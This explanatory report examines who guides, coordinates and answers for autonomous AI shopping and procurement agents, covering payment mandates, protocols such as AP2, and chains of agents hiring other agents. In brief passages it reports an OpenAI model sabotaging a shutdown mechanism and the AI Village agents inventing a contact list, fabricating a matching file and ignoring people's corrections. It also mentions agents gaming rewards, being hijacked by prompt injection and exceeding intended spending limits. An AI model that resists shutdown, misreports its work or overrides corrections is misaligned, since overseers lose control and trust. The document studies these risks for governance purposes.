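# Human roles in coordinating and holding accountable autonomous AI agents in commerce

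## AI agents as buyers, sellers and managers, and what it means to answer for them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or signing contracts, with limited human review. In commerce, agents reorder household goods, book flights, issue refunds, bargain over prices and, in a few trials, run entire shops. People still choose what an agent is for, keep it from interfering with other agents, and answer for the result when it buys the wrong thing. These roles used to fall to the person doing the work. A clerk who placed an order usually knew why the firm wanted it and could lose their job over a bad one. When an agent places the order, people have to decide again who takes on the other roles.

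In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt contrasts agents with chatbots, which produce text on request and leave a person to act on it. An agent contains the same kind of language model as a chatbot and differs mostly in the software around it, which lets it break a goal into steps, keep notes outside the model, and call other programs, such as a search engine or a shop's checkout. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of an agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds without asking anyone. Its lawyers think the ability to act matters legally because it moves AI from disputes about content into the law of conduct, such as contract and computer access law.

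"Limited human review" is a matter of degree. Many shopping agents still ask the customer to confirm before they pay, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out, so they are only partly independent.

### One purchase and the people behind it

Suppose the manager of a dental practice tells an AI shopping agent to keep the practice supplied with paper towels for under $40 a month. The company that built the agent is its developer. A supermarket chain that offers the agent in its app is the deployer. The manager, who typed the instruction, is the user, and the practice, whose money the agent spends, is the principal. The seller is a merchant, which may have an agent of its own.

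One party often fills several of these roles. Someone using an agent to buy towels for their own kitchen is both user and principal, and Meta is both developer and deployer of Muse, the free personal agent it introduced in September 2026. Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature sends a customer's payment and address details to an outside merchant, so that the customer can buy the merchant's goods without leaving Amazon. This puts Amazon in a more awkward position, because it supplies the agent while also running a shop that competes for the same order. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a provider whose agent favours the provider's own goods may break antitrust and consumer protection law.

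Suppose the towels arrive and do not fit the dispenser. The manager never mentioned a dispenser, and the app didn't prompt for that detail. The model may have misread the listing, and the merchant may have written it badly. Baker McKenzie reads US law as generally holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable, rather than the software itself. That still leaves open whether the manager, the app company, the model developer or the merchant is responsible.

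### How much agents were buying by December 2026

Most figures about AI and holiday shopping measure something broader than purchases by agents. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of data from the fraud-prevention company Forter, separates shoppers who click through to a store from an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed itself. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports Adobe's finding that AI-generated traffic to US retail sites had risen 91% in a year. It also cites a Salesforce forecast, made before the season, of $75.8 billion in AI-driven sales for the week, which covers far more than orders placed by agents.

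AI agents made a tiny share of purchases. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period of 2025, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. Another payment company, Adyen, put agent transactions below 0.5% of what it processed that weekend, as *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports. Accertify, another fraud-prevention firm, found agents placing orders at 55% of the online retailers in its sample but making well under 1% of the purchases.

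Agent purchases grew fast from almost nothing. Stripe reported that they reached up to 115 times their 1 September level, an annual rate above $1 billion, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). That rate is extrapolated from the busiest shopping days of the year, and it implies that agents were spending some tens of thousands of dollars a day on 1 September. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season but did not publish the number of orders. In its data, Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November, after barely two months on the market, and the average agent order that season was $218, against $98 for purchases people made directly.

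Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture's marketing arm, predicted that agents would make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday in 2027. Accenture's own survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries gives some reason to doubt this. Although 74% would trust a personal AI agent over their best friend to make a purchase for them, only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. Their caution looks reasonable given a trial described in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

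These figures cover only buying, mostly by consumers. They leave out the agents that answer complaints, set prices or negotiate on a firm's behalf, so they understate how much discretion software already has in commerce.

### Guidance, coordination and accountability

Guidance means choosing an agent's goals and limits, which is hard because a short instruction leaves nearly everything open. Kolt discusses a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent is told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. That instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must check back, and whether it may hire other agents. Whoever decides these points is guiding the agent. If nobody does, the agent's behaviour settles them by default.

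Coordination means fitting many agents' actions together, so that the practice's stock agent and its cleaning contractor's agent do not both buy the towels. The difficulty grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs that might interact, and fifty can form 1,225. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that oversight requires the responsible people to be able to interpret what agents are doing and intervene, and that a larger system gives them more activity to follow and makes it harder to interpret. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the management term "span of control", the number of subordinates one manager can handle, and treats the equivalent number for agents as an open research question.

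Accountability means having to explain an action and facing consequences if the explanation is inadequate. Someone can guide and coordinate an agent without being accountable for it, or be accountable for it without having been able to guide or coordinate it.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a software project whose operator let agents write the code and do much of the technical review. The operator still decided what went into the live product and which lessons the agents carried forward, and kept the live data out of their reach, but lost the close knowledge of the work that comes from reading it line by line. Adding an AI reviewer did not restore that knowledge, and the operator then also had to judge how much the reviewer had actually checked. This is a single project, in software rather than trade, but a shop owner who approves a weekly purchasing plan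 drawn up by one agent and vetted by another would be in much the same position.

The more troubling split leaves a person accountable without meaningful control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) raises this danger for research teams, where a person who signs off on an AI system's recommendation may take the blame for the outcome. Commercial law can have a similar effect. A recent California statute bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, so the statute does not make them liable for everything their software does. But a small retailer cannot escape a claim merely by showing that nobody at the shop made the decision.

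### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

A human buyer who wastes an employer's money can lose a bonus or a job, or be found liable in court. These sanctions work because the buyer has something to lose, but an AI agent has no savings or career. Kolt finds it unclear how anyone could apply financial penalties or social disapproval to an agent.

An injured customer cannot sue an AI agent either. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be a principal or an agent in the legal sense. Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present", and that some scholars would treat a computer used as an agent the way the law treats a human one. Most scholars accept the Restatement's view.

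A developer can retrain a model so that it makes a given mistake less often. This repairs the model but does not compensate the customer who lost money, and people at the company decide whether to do it.

Legislators could give agents legal standing, as they once did for corporations. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this would require an agent to have assets in its own name that a court could seize. It would also need a stable identity, but Hadfield and Koh observe that agents do not yet have an equivalent of people's birth records or firms' company registers. Without one, a merchant who blacklists a dishonest agent has little assurance that the next one is not the same software under another name. For now, sanctions have to be imposed on a person or a company, and they help only if that party could have prevented the harm or can at least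 pay for it.

### Where principal-agent theory fits and where it does not

Economists analyze delegation using principal-agent theory. In the original theory, a principal hires a human agent, such as a company manager, who knows more about the task and has their own interests. Because the principal cannot watch everything, the agent may slack off or serve themselves. The standard remedies are pay that depends on results, monitoring, and penalties.

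Much of this also applies to software. The shopping agent has scanned hundreds of listings and the dental practice has seen one, which is the information gap the theory describes. Hadfield and Koh also compare designing an AI system to writing an employment contract. No contract can cover every situation, and no designer can fully specify what an AI system should aim for, so both leave gaps that the agent will fill somehow.

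The remedies carry over less well. A bonus only works on someone who wants the money. Monitoring only works if the principal can keep up, and Kolt doubts this for agents that work very fast or act in unexpected ways. Laziness, a focus of much of the economic literature, may rarely be a problem, since designers can in principle build agents with no aversion to work. The theory also largely leaves out a resource that human managers use all the time. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a manager relies on a subordinate's professional upbringing and on conversation, and can ask whether the subordinate understands why a task matters. An AI agent has no such upbringing, and talking to it may not change how it behaves next time, so the principal has to spell out the reasons in advance.

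Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have anything like interests of their own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that the vocabulary of delegation applies to AI agents, but the assumption that an agent is self-interested does not. Hadfield and Koh are less sure. They cite experiments in which language models chose as consistently as a textbook consumer, others that cast doubt on whether those preferences are stable, and a safety test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. They conclude that nobody can be certain what these systems are optimising. On either view, an agent can act in ways its principal does not want, and paying it more will not fix this.

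The theory applies most easily to the companies involved. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover the cost of running Muse with fees on the purchases its agents make. Meta would then earn money from a completed purchase even if it was a bad one for the user. This is an ordinary conflict of interest between people and a firm, and the usual remedies can address it.

A thousand copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once, and Hadfield and Koh warn that errors of this kind do not cancel out across the economy. Human buyers' mistakes partly cancel out because they differ from person to person.

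### Formal and effective authority

Today's shopping agents mostly leave the final decision to a person. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, for instance, would let users set spending caps and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. How useful this is depends on whether the person has effective authority (the knowledge, time and power to decide) as well as formal authority (the right to decide).

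The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction in 1997 between formal and "real" authority, arguing that real authority goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their argument to AI, saying that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Visa's trial shows how this could happen in a shop. If the agent never asks about the games console and offers three televisions that will not work with it, the customer has the right to refuse all three but no way of knowing that a fourth would have been better.

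*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* argues that an approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for more checks, and actually overrule the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores from the system are not enough, because they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a reviewer needs competence and time. It also describes cases where a system's technical access exceeds its permission. If the practice's $40 limit appears only in the manager's instructions, and the agent holds a card with a $5,000 limit, the agent can in effect spend up to $5,000.

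When an approver loses effective authority, some of it passes to the software and some to the people who design and configure it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the likelihood that anyone will obey it. In this framework, the most consequential gap between the two for AI agents is in their design and configuration, which few people examine. In the paper towel example, some of the authority lies with whoever at the supermarket chain chose how the app ranks products, a person the dental practice has never heard of.

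Formal authority is easier to prove afterwards than effective authority, since a signature, a job title or a click on "approve" leaves a record. But a person needs effective authority to stop a bad purchase. A purchasing officer who has to clear 400 orders from AI agents in an eight-hour day puts their name on every order but has only 72 seconds to review each.

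## How a person gives an agent authority to spend

An agent told to spend no more than $40 can still spend $5,000 if its card allows it. Payment companies want to prevent this with mandates, which are records, usually signed cryptographically, of what a person has authorised an agent to do. A merchant or digital wallet can check the mandate before any money moves, so the limit no longer depends on the agent obeying it.

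Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed attempt to set out how a person authorizes an agent to spend. Google launched it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. The launch version had separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the basket and the payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, covering one basket at one price.

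AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or message hijacks a language model. The checks therefore run in conventional code, and the screen where the buyer gives consent, called the Trusted Surface, must not rely on a language model.

### With the buyer present

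Suppose the manager of the dental practice is at a desk and wants paper towels today. Under AP2 the purchase would go like this:

1. The manager asks the agent for towels. The agent fills a basket at a merchant and goes to the checkout.
2. The merchant signs the basket digitally, which commits it to the items and the price.
3. The agent picks a card from the practice's digital wallet and drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate.
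4. The Trusted Surface shows the manager both mandates. The manager approves with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface signs them.
5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the basket it signed and asks for payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket, takes the money and signs a receipt. The merchant signs another.

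Both mandates contain a hash of the basket, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so a thief cannot attach a stolen Payment Mandate to a different order. The hash also keeps the practice's shopping fairly private, because the merchant sees that the practice ordered towels, while the card network sees the amount, the payee and the hash. If the practice later disputes the purchase, someone has to combine the two halves of the record, but version 0.2 does not specify how to retrieve them or how long to keep them.

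AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout would often work just as well when the buyer is present to approve the actual basket. Mandates are more useful when the buyer isn't there to approve it.

### With the buyer absent

This time the manager wants the agent to buy towels later, without asking again. The agent has to state how it has interpreted the task, and the manager approves that interpretation with a fingerprint. The Trusted Surface then signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other software can use them.

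The manager then leaves. When the agent finds a basket that seems to fit, the merchant signs it as before, but now the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The agent presents them with the open mandates, and the merchant and the wallet check that the purchase meets the manager's conditions.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | The buyer, or the agent's provider on the buyer's behalf | Merchant |
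| Closed Checkout Mandate | The final basket, signed by the merchant | The buyer or provider if the buyer is present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, total budget, payee, card, payment dates and repeat purchases | The buyer, or the agent's provider on the buyer's behalf | Wallet, card network, payment processor |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The exact amount, payee and card, and the hash of the basket | The buyer or provider if the buyer is present, otherwise the agent | Wallet, card network, payment processor |

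In the documentation's example, a person authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200. The mandate lasts an hour, and the agent signs a $199 purchase within 20 seconds.

Under AP2, a wallet can sign a mandate with a credential that an independent issuer has given the buyer. The company that supplies the agent can also sign a mandate with its own key, once its app has collected the buyer's consent. A merchant that accepts a mandate signed by the company relies on that company's statement that the buyer agreed.

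A mandate also limits the damage a bad agent can do. If the practice authorises one payment of up to $40 a month for a year, it can lose at most $480, whatever the agent buys. This limit depends on someone counting the payments, which the wallet must do for repeat purchases. A one-off mandate gives weaker protection, because a hijacked agent could show the same open mandate to two merchants, and the sale would look valid to each. AP2 makes the agent's side responsible for preventing this. Wallets and card networks may reject the duplicate, but AP2 does not require them to.

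### Tokens, caps and the return of the confirm button

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a retailer build its own shopping integration with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) describes it as an open payment standard. AP2 is mainly for proving what the buyer authorised and leaves catalogues and checkouts to other standards, so the two protocols compete less directly than their names suggest.

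The Stripe protocol powered Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Quartz reports that OpenAI charged merchants 4% of each sale, few joined, and OpenAI shelved the feature in March 2026. This is weak evidence about whether shoppers want to delegate, because they had few shops to choose from.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced a second attempt, with Visa. OpenAI's agents would shop, and Visa would authorise the payments and watch for fraud. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa's tokens are bound to a particular agent and that users could set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approval above a threshold. Global News adds that agents could use the cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved. These controls overlap with AP2's. A cap at the card network stops an overspend, but AP2 also gives the merchant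 signed conditions about the goods, which the merchant can check before the sale and produce in a dispute. The companies gave no launch date or price at the announcement.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. The wallet serves "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa cards. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the payment sequence, which resembles AP2 with the buyer present. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point.

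Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that OpenAI wants users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa also expected approvals to decline as trust grew, with people approving most purchases at first (Fortune, 2026).

The buyer's permission is not enough if the merchant refuses to deal with agents. Amazon stops ChatGPT's agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets. Other merchants block agents by accident because they tuned their fraud filters to stop automated checkouts. OpenAI has asked these merchants to adopt Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, to distinguish a customer's agent from a scalper's.

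Withdrawing permission is the least developed of the buyer's controls. AP2 recommends that each mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the job. It also says that the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates, and that notifying them of purchases is important. But these are only recommendations, and version 0.2 does not cover how to manage a mandate after a separate wallet has signed it. A manager who changes suppliers in March could easily forget a mandate from January.

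### From approving a purchase to approving an instruction

A buyer who approves an instruction rather than a specific purchase consents earlier and knows less. The manager approves any purchase that fits a description, including ones nobody has thought of yet, rather than two packs of a particular towel at $31. The agent picks among them, and the merchant's and wallet's software checks the pick against the description.

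The purchasing officer with 400 orders and 72 seconds for each could instead write 20 mandates, each covering 20 orders, and spend 24 minutes on each mandate. That could restore some of the effective authority that rushed sign-offs take away. Mistakes can also do more damage, however, because one badly worded mandate can spoil 20 orders before anyone notices.

The evidence in a dispute also changes. Global News reports that for an agent's purchase, as for any other, Visa will ask whether the consumer really intended it and whether the merchant processed it correctly. A record that the buyer pressed a confirm button is strong evidence of intent, but under an open mandate the record shows only that the purchase fell within limits the buyer once accepted. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, acknowledged that the approach might change for cases where both answers are yes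 and something still went wrong.

US law gives providers a reason to keep asking for confirmation before a purchase, at least for now. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, people can back out of a purchase made through an automated system if it gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, even their own. Providers cannot override this rule in their terms of service, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites this as a reason many agents still ask for confirmation. It is unclear whether approving a mandate three weeks before the purchase would count as such a chance.

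Forestell imagines habit leading users to let an agent buy without asking them first. After a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" Those approvals may be good evidence that the agent can be trusted to buy paper towels, but they are much weaker evidence that it can be trusted with the user's first holiday booking. They are hardly evidence at all if the user had stopped reading the screen by the fiftieth purchase.

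### A purchase that meets every term

Here is a mandate that the practice manager might reasonably approve on 1 December:

> Buy two packs of paper towels, choosing from the three products on the attached list. Use either of the two suppliers named. Pay no more than $40 in total. Pay between 1 and 31 December 2026. Ask the practice manager before paying more than $30.

AP2 can already express most of this. It identifies products by code and merchants by name, and it has fields for a maximum amount and a payment window. Version 0.2 has no condition for asking the user, so someone would have to add one, with a name, a format and an exact test. Wallets and merchants must treat any condition they do not recognise as failed. This default is safe because they can then bring the manager back to approve the basket, but they would interrupt the manager for every order until they supported the new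 condition.

Suppose the practice uses its last towel on 9 December. The agent waits for a better price and buys two packs for $29 in a year-end sale on 31 December. The purchase meets the mandate's conditions on product, supplier, amount and date, and the agent doesn't have to ask for approval because the price is under $30. By then the staff have gone three weeks without towels. The manager wanted the practice not to run out, but the mandate doesn't include that requirement.

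Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, gives a more expensive example in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026). Wagman imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered. Wagman concludes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that current payment systems can verify only the authorization to spend. There is no settled rule for who should bear the loss.

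This describes payment systems accurately, and AP2's documentation describes its own protections in much the same way. They cap the cost of a poor choice but don't improve the choice. The claim goes too far, though, when applied to what people delegate. A manager who lists three acceptable towels has authorised the agent to judge between them. The family asked for a holiday and named no flights, so it plainly wanted the agent to use judgement, but there was no record of the standard the agent should judge by.

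How much this matters depends on how wide the mandate is. The sneaker buyer named the product and the shop, which left the agent almost nothing to decide. Fortune describes a much wider mandate in a Mastercard scheme, where a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch. A spending limit does not ensure that those advertisements will sell any coffee.

### How far richer mandates could help

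Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept, and the conditions under which the agent must check with them, such as before booking anything nonrefundable. AP2 allows this because anyone can define a new condition. But each condition needs a test that conventional code can run, and some of the holiday's failures would be much easier to test for than others.

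The wrong weekend is the easiest mistake to rule out. AP2's existing date condition covers only when the agent pays, but a condition on travel dates would be simple to write. Refundability is nearly as easy to check if airlines describe their fares in a standard way. "Near the beach" is harder because it needs an agreed measure. A sample task in AP2's documentation has the same problem. It asks the agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 can record the price limit as a number, but its standard product condition can handle "close" only if somebody first lists the acceptable seats.

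The missing bags are harder to prevent for another reason. A mandate could easily require them, but the family would have had to think of them beforehand. People often find out what they care about by looking at the options, and here the agent does the looking. A detailed questionnaire might help, but past a certain length it would take more time than booking the flights without an agent.

Some conditions depend on facts that the merchant and the wallet cannot verify. "Buy when one pack is left" would have protected the dental practice, but a towel supplier can't check the practice's stock and would have to trust the agent's count. Under AP2, the merchant also has a conflict of interest, because it checks the basket against the buyer's conditions and wants the sale. This is harmless when the condition is a product code, since anyone can repeat the check later, but a hotel has an incentive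 to interpret "near the beach" loosely.

More detailed conditions also reveal more about the buyer. AP2 lets the agent reveal only the conditions that apply to a given purchase, and it keeps the price limit in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. But it also allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor. A towel supplier that processed its own payments might learn in January that the practice will pay up to $40, and price February's towels at $39.99.

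A mandate cannot prove that an agent acted in the buyer's interest. To address this, Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty modelled on the best-interest rules for financial advisers. Such a duty would be relevant to the fees Meta hopes to earn through Muse, but OpenAI currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases.

The most useful addition is probably a better set of rules for when the agent should ask the buyer. A buyer who cannot foresee every bad outcome can still name some warning signs, such as a nonrefundable fare, an unfamiliar seller or a price well above last month's. It would be unwise to rely on the agent to recognize when it is unsure, since many agents in Visa's shopping trial failed to ask an obvious question. Rules based on facts in the merchant's signed basket would avoid that problem. They would still have to prompt few questions, because a manager who gets 30 a day is back to approving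 purchases one at a time.

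## How agents that hire and trade with one another are coordinated

The towel mandate covers one agent making one kind of purchase. Bigger jobs may involve several agents, because an agent can pass part of its task to another agent or to a person, which is called sub-delegation. Suppose the dental practice opens a second clinic, and the manager tells the practice's agent to stock it by 1 March for under $6,000. The agent needs quotes for gloves and masks, a delivery slot, and someone to mount the towel dispensers. It could run its own helper agents, contract with a supplier's agent, or ask for bids in a market.

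### Hierarchies, contracts and markets

In a hierarchy, a lead agent splits the job, gives the pieces to sub-agents and combines the results. One organisation runs them all, so its staff choose the goal, tools and permissions, and can stop the work. Commercial coding agents already work this way, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. As of mid-2026, the institute had not seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Someone also has to plan the shutdown, because sub-agents can keep running after a person stops the lead agent. The institute recommends a stop signal that reaches every sub-agent and a time limit on each.

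A company can't give orders to another company's agents, so the two sides need a contract. In the Contract Net Protocol (1980), one agent announces a task, other agents bid, and the first agent picks a winner. People at the companies still have to settle what the terms mean. If the agent for a clinic ordering gloves reads "deadline" as the day the gloves arrive, and the supplier's agent reads it as the day they leave the warehouse, both agents can follow the contract as they read it and the clinic can still open without gloves.

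In a market, an operator sets rules for everyone, and prices do much of the coordinating. People at the operator decide who may join, what sellers can see about each other, and how to settle disputes. Agents that meet on the open internet may have no common rules at all. The Gradient Institute advises assuming that any unknown agent there may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

### Splitting a job and choosing who does it

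*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, is a detailed design for how an agent should delegate work, not a running system. Under its "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If the task is too vague or too expensive to check, the agent splits it into smaller ones. For example, it might split "stock the clinic" into tasks such as "deliver 12 boxes of medium gloves by 27 February". Splitting doesn't help with matters of taste, such as the choice of waiting-room chairs, so a person has to say what they want. The agent also marks some tasks for people to do, such as fitting the dispensers, and takes into account that people are slower and more expensive.

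The agent then advertises each piece on a market hub where agents and people can bid. It checks the bidders' digital certificates and may negotiate before choosing. The contract sets out the test for success, the penalty for failure, and the compensation the bidder receives if the client cancels. Price alone rarely determines the best bid, because speed, quality, privacy and the risk of failure also matter. The manager has to decide how much extra to pay for a reliable supplier, since this can't be worked out from the bids. A bidder's record is of limited help, because an agent can build a spotless one by accepting only easy jobs.

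The DeepMind researchers accept that the negotiating and checking can cost more than a small, routine task is worth. An auction would therefore be unnecessary for a $31 towel order.

### Permissions, monitoring and responsibility

An agent that delegates part of its task to another agent should pass on only the authority that part needs. The practice's agent, which has $6,000 to spend, might let a procurement agent spend $1,500 on gloves and masks, and the procurement agent might let a freight agent book one delivery for up to $120. A hijacked freight agent could then waste at most $120.

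These limits can go out of date during a job. The Gradient Institute imagines a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 mid-negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The remedy is for the agent to check its authority again before every action that needs permission.

Monitoring gets harder as the chain of hired agents grows. The practice's agent has no contract with the freight agent, and the procurement agent may want to keep its suppliers secret. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore proposes that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report back up the chain. The practice's agent checks whether the procurement agent can monitor competently, perhaps by relying on a third party's certificate. A signed report can still be wrong, because the signature only shows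 who made it.

Responsibility follows the same contracts. Each company is liable for its subcontractors, so if the freight agent loses the gloves, the practice claims against the procurement company, which claims against the freight company. But in a long chain the manager cannot reasonably audit the fifth agent, so the framework adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. In practice the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability, and it would presumably charge for this.

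People have to decide which failures agents may handle on their own. The framework lets agents reassign failed work automatically if they can undo the damage, but when an important, irreversible task fails, they must stop the work or refer it to a person.

### Why a chain fails more often than any of its links

Suppose the glove order passes through five agents, belonging to the practice, a procurement firm, a distributor, a freight broker and a courier. If each agent follows its instruction 98% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90%. About 96 out of 1,000 orders go wrong.

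Each company fails at most 2% of the time, so all five can truthfully report that they met a 98% standard even though nearly one in ten of the practice's orders fails. For the chain to reach 98%, each agent would need to succeed about 99.6% of the time. Checks that caught and fixed half of each agent's errors would raise the chain's success rate to about 95%. Someone has to be responsible for comparing the final result with the original request, because none of the five companies would discover the problem from its own figures.

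Assuming that the agents fail independently is a simplification. If all five failed on the same orders, the chain would still work 98% of the time. But real agents also pass on one another's mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study in which agents planned, carried out and criticised a task. A bad initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. A second model's opinion may not help much either. In a comparison of more than 350 language models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

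An incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a workspace, shows how agents can come to accept another agent's error. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, until a person ended the search.

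### Fencing agent markets and steering them

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of digital markets in which agents trade with each other. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. A sealed market would keep a crash from spreading to the human economy, but it would be useless because people want agents to buy real things. One compromise is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Agents that spend dollars through Visa or Mastercard have no such barrier. Adding one later would be hard because permeability results from the separate choices of many companies.

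Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user receives the same budget of agent currency. Agents would bid for shared resources, such as computing time or access to data, according to how much their users wanted them. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair result is that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. In a simpler trade between two agents that want the same hotel room, one accepts a payment from the other to give way and spends it on something its user cares about more.

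Agents with equal budgets won't necessarily get equal results. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same money, and they cite early studies in which stronger assistants negotiated better deals. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to have their interests taken into account.

The paper also proposes "mission economies", which would reward agents for advancing a shared goal. It suggests testing the idea in small trials, such as running a university campus's energy grid. People would choose the goal, ideally democratically. This choice is difficult because pursuing a simple target can damage something the target leaves out. Agents might also find ways to collect the reward without advancing the goal.

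### The institutions behind a market

Hadfield and Koh begin with the legal institutions that human traders take for granted. Agents still have no equivalent of a company register, and one remedy would be to create a register that ties each agent to a person or company answerable for everything it does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and that it generally limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority. An instruction as open as Suleyman's, to make $1 million, sets almost no limits on that authority.

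Markets also need records of past conduct so that traders can avoid cheats. Longer records are not always better, because they can lead traders to give all their business to a few agents with long, clean histories, leaving newcomers with none. Someone has to decide whether one accidental breach of contract should bar an agent for good.

Hadfield and Koh also discuss licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and rules that confine some agents to approved platforms. Regulators would struggle to set the standards because they cannot judge an AI model by testing the finished product, as they would a car. They would need to see how the developer trained it, which companies now treat as a trade secret. Hadfield and Koh leave most of these choices open, but they are clear that trade among agents will not settle them. Developers may even have a financial incentive to sell shops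 agents that are good at keeping prices high together.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that algorithms do this in laboratories and in real markets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in local markets with two or three sellers. Those algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

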